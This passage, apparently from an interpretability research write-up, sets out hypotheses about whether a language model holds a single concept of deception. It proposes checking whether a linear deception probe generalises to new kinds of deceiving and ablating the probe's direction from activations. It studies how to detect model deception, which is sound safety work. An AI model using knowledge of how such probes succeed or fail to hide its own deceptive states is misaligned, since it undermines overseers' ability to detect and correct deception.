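| Fragmentary concept | Fails | Good for some kinds, poor for others | Good for all kinds |
| Loose family | Fails for some kinds | Inconsistent where people disagree | Disagreement about some kinds |
| Confounded probes | Succeeds now that the wording matches | Good for all kinds | Good for all kinds |

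The probe might also fail on new kinds of deception even though the model answers questions about all the stories well. That would suggest the model has one concept of deception and several ways of deceiving, like the woman who bluffs at poker and praises bad cooking.

If the probe succeeds, the researchers could remove the probe's direction from the model's activations and ask about the stories again. If the model can no longer identify who would be misled, but can still answer other questions about the same stories, it probably uses the same representation to deceive and to reason about deception. If its answers don't change, the probe has probably found something about the deceiving state that the model doesn't need to reason about deception.
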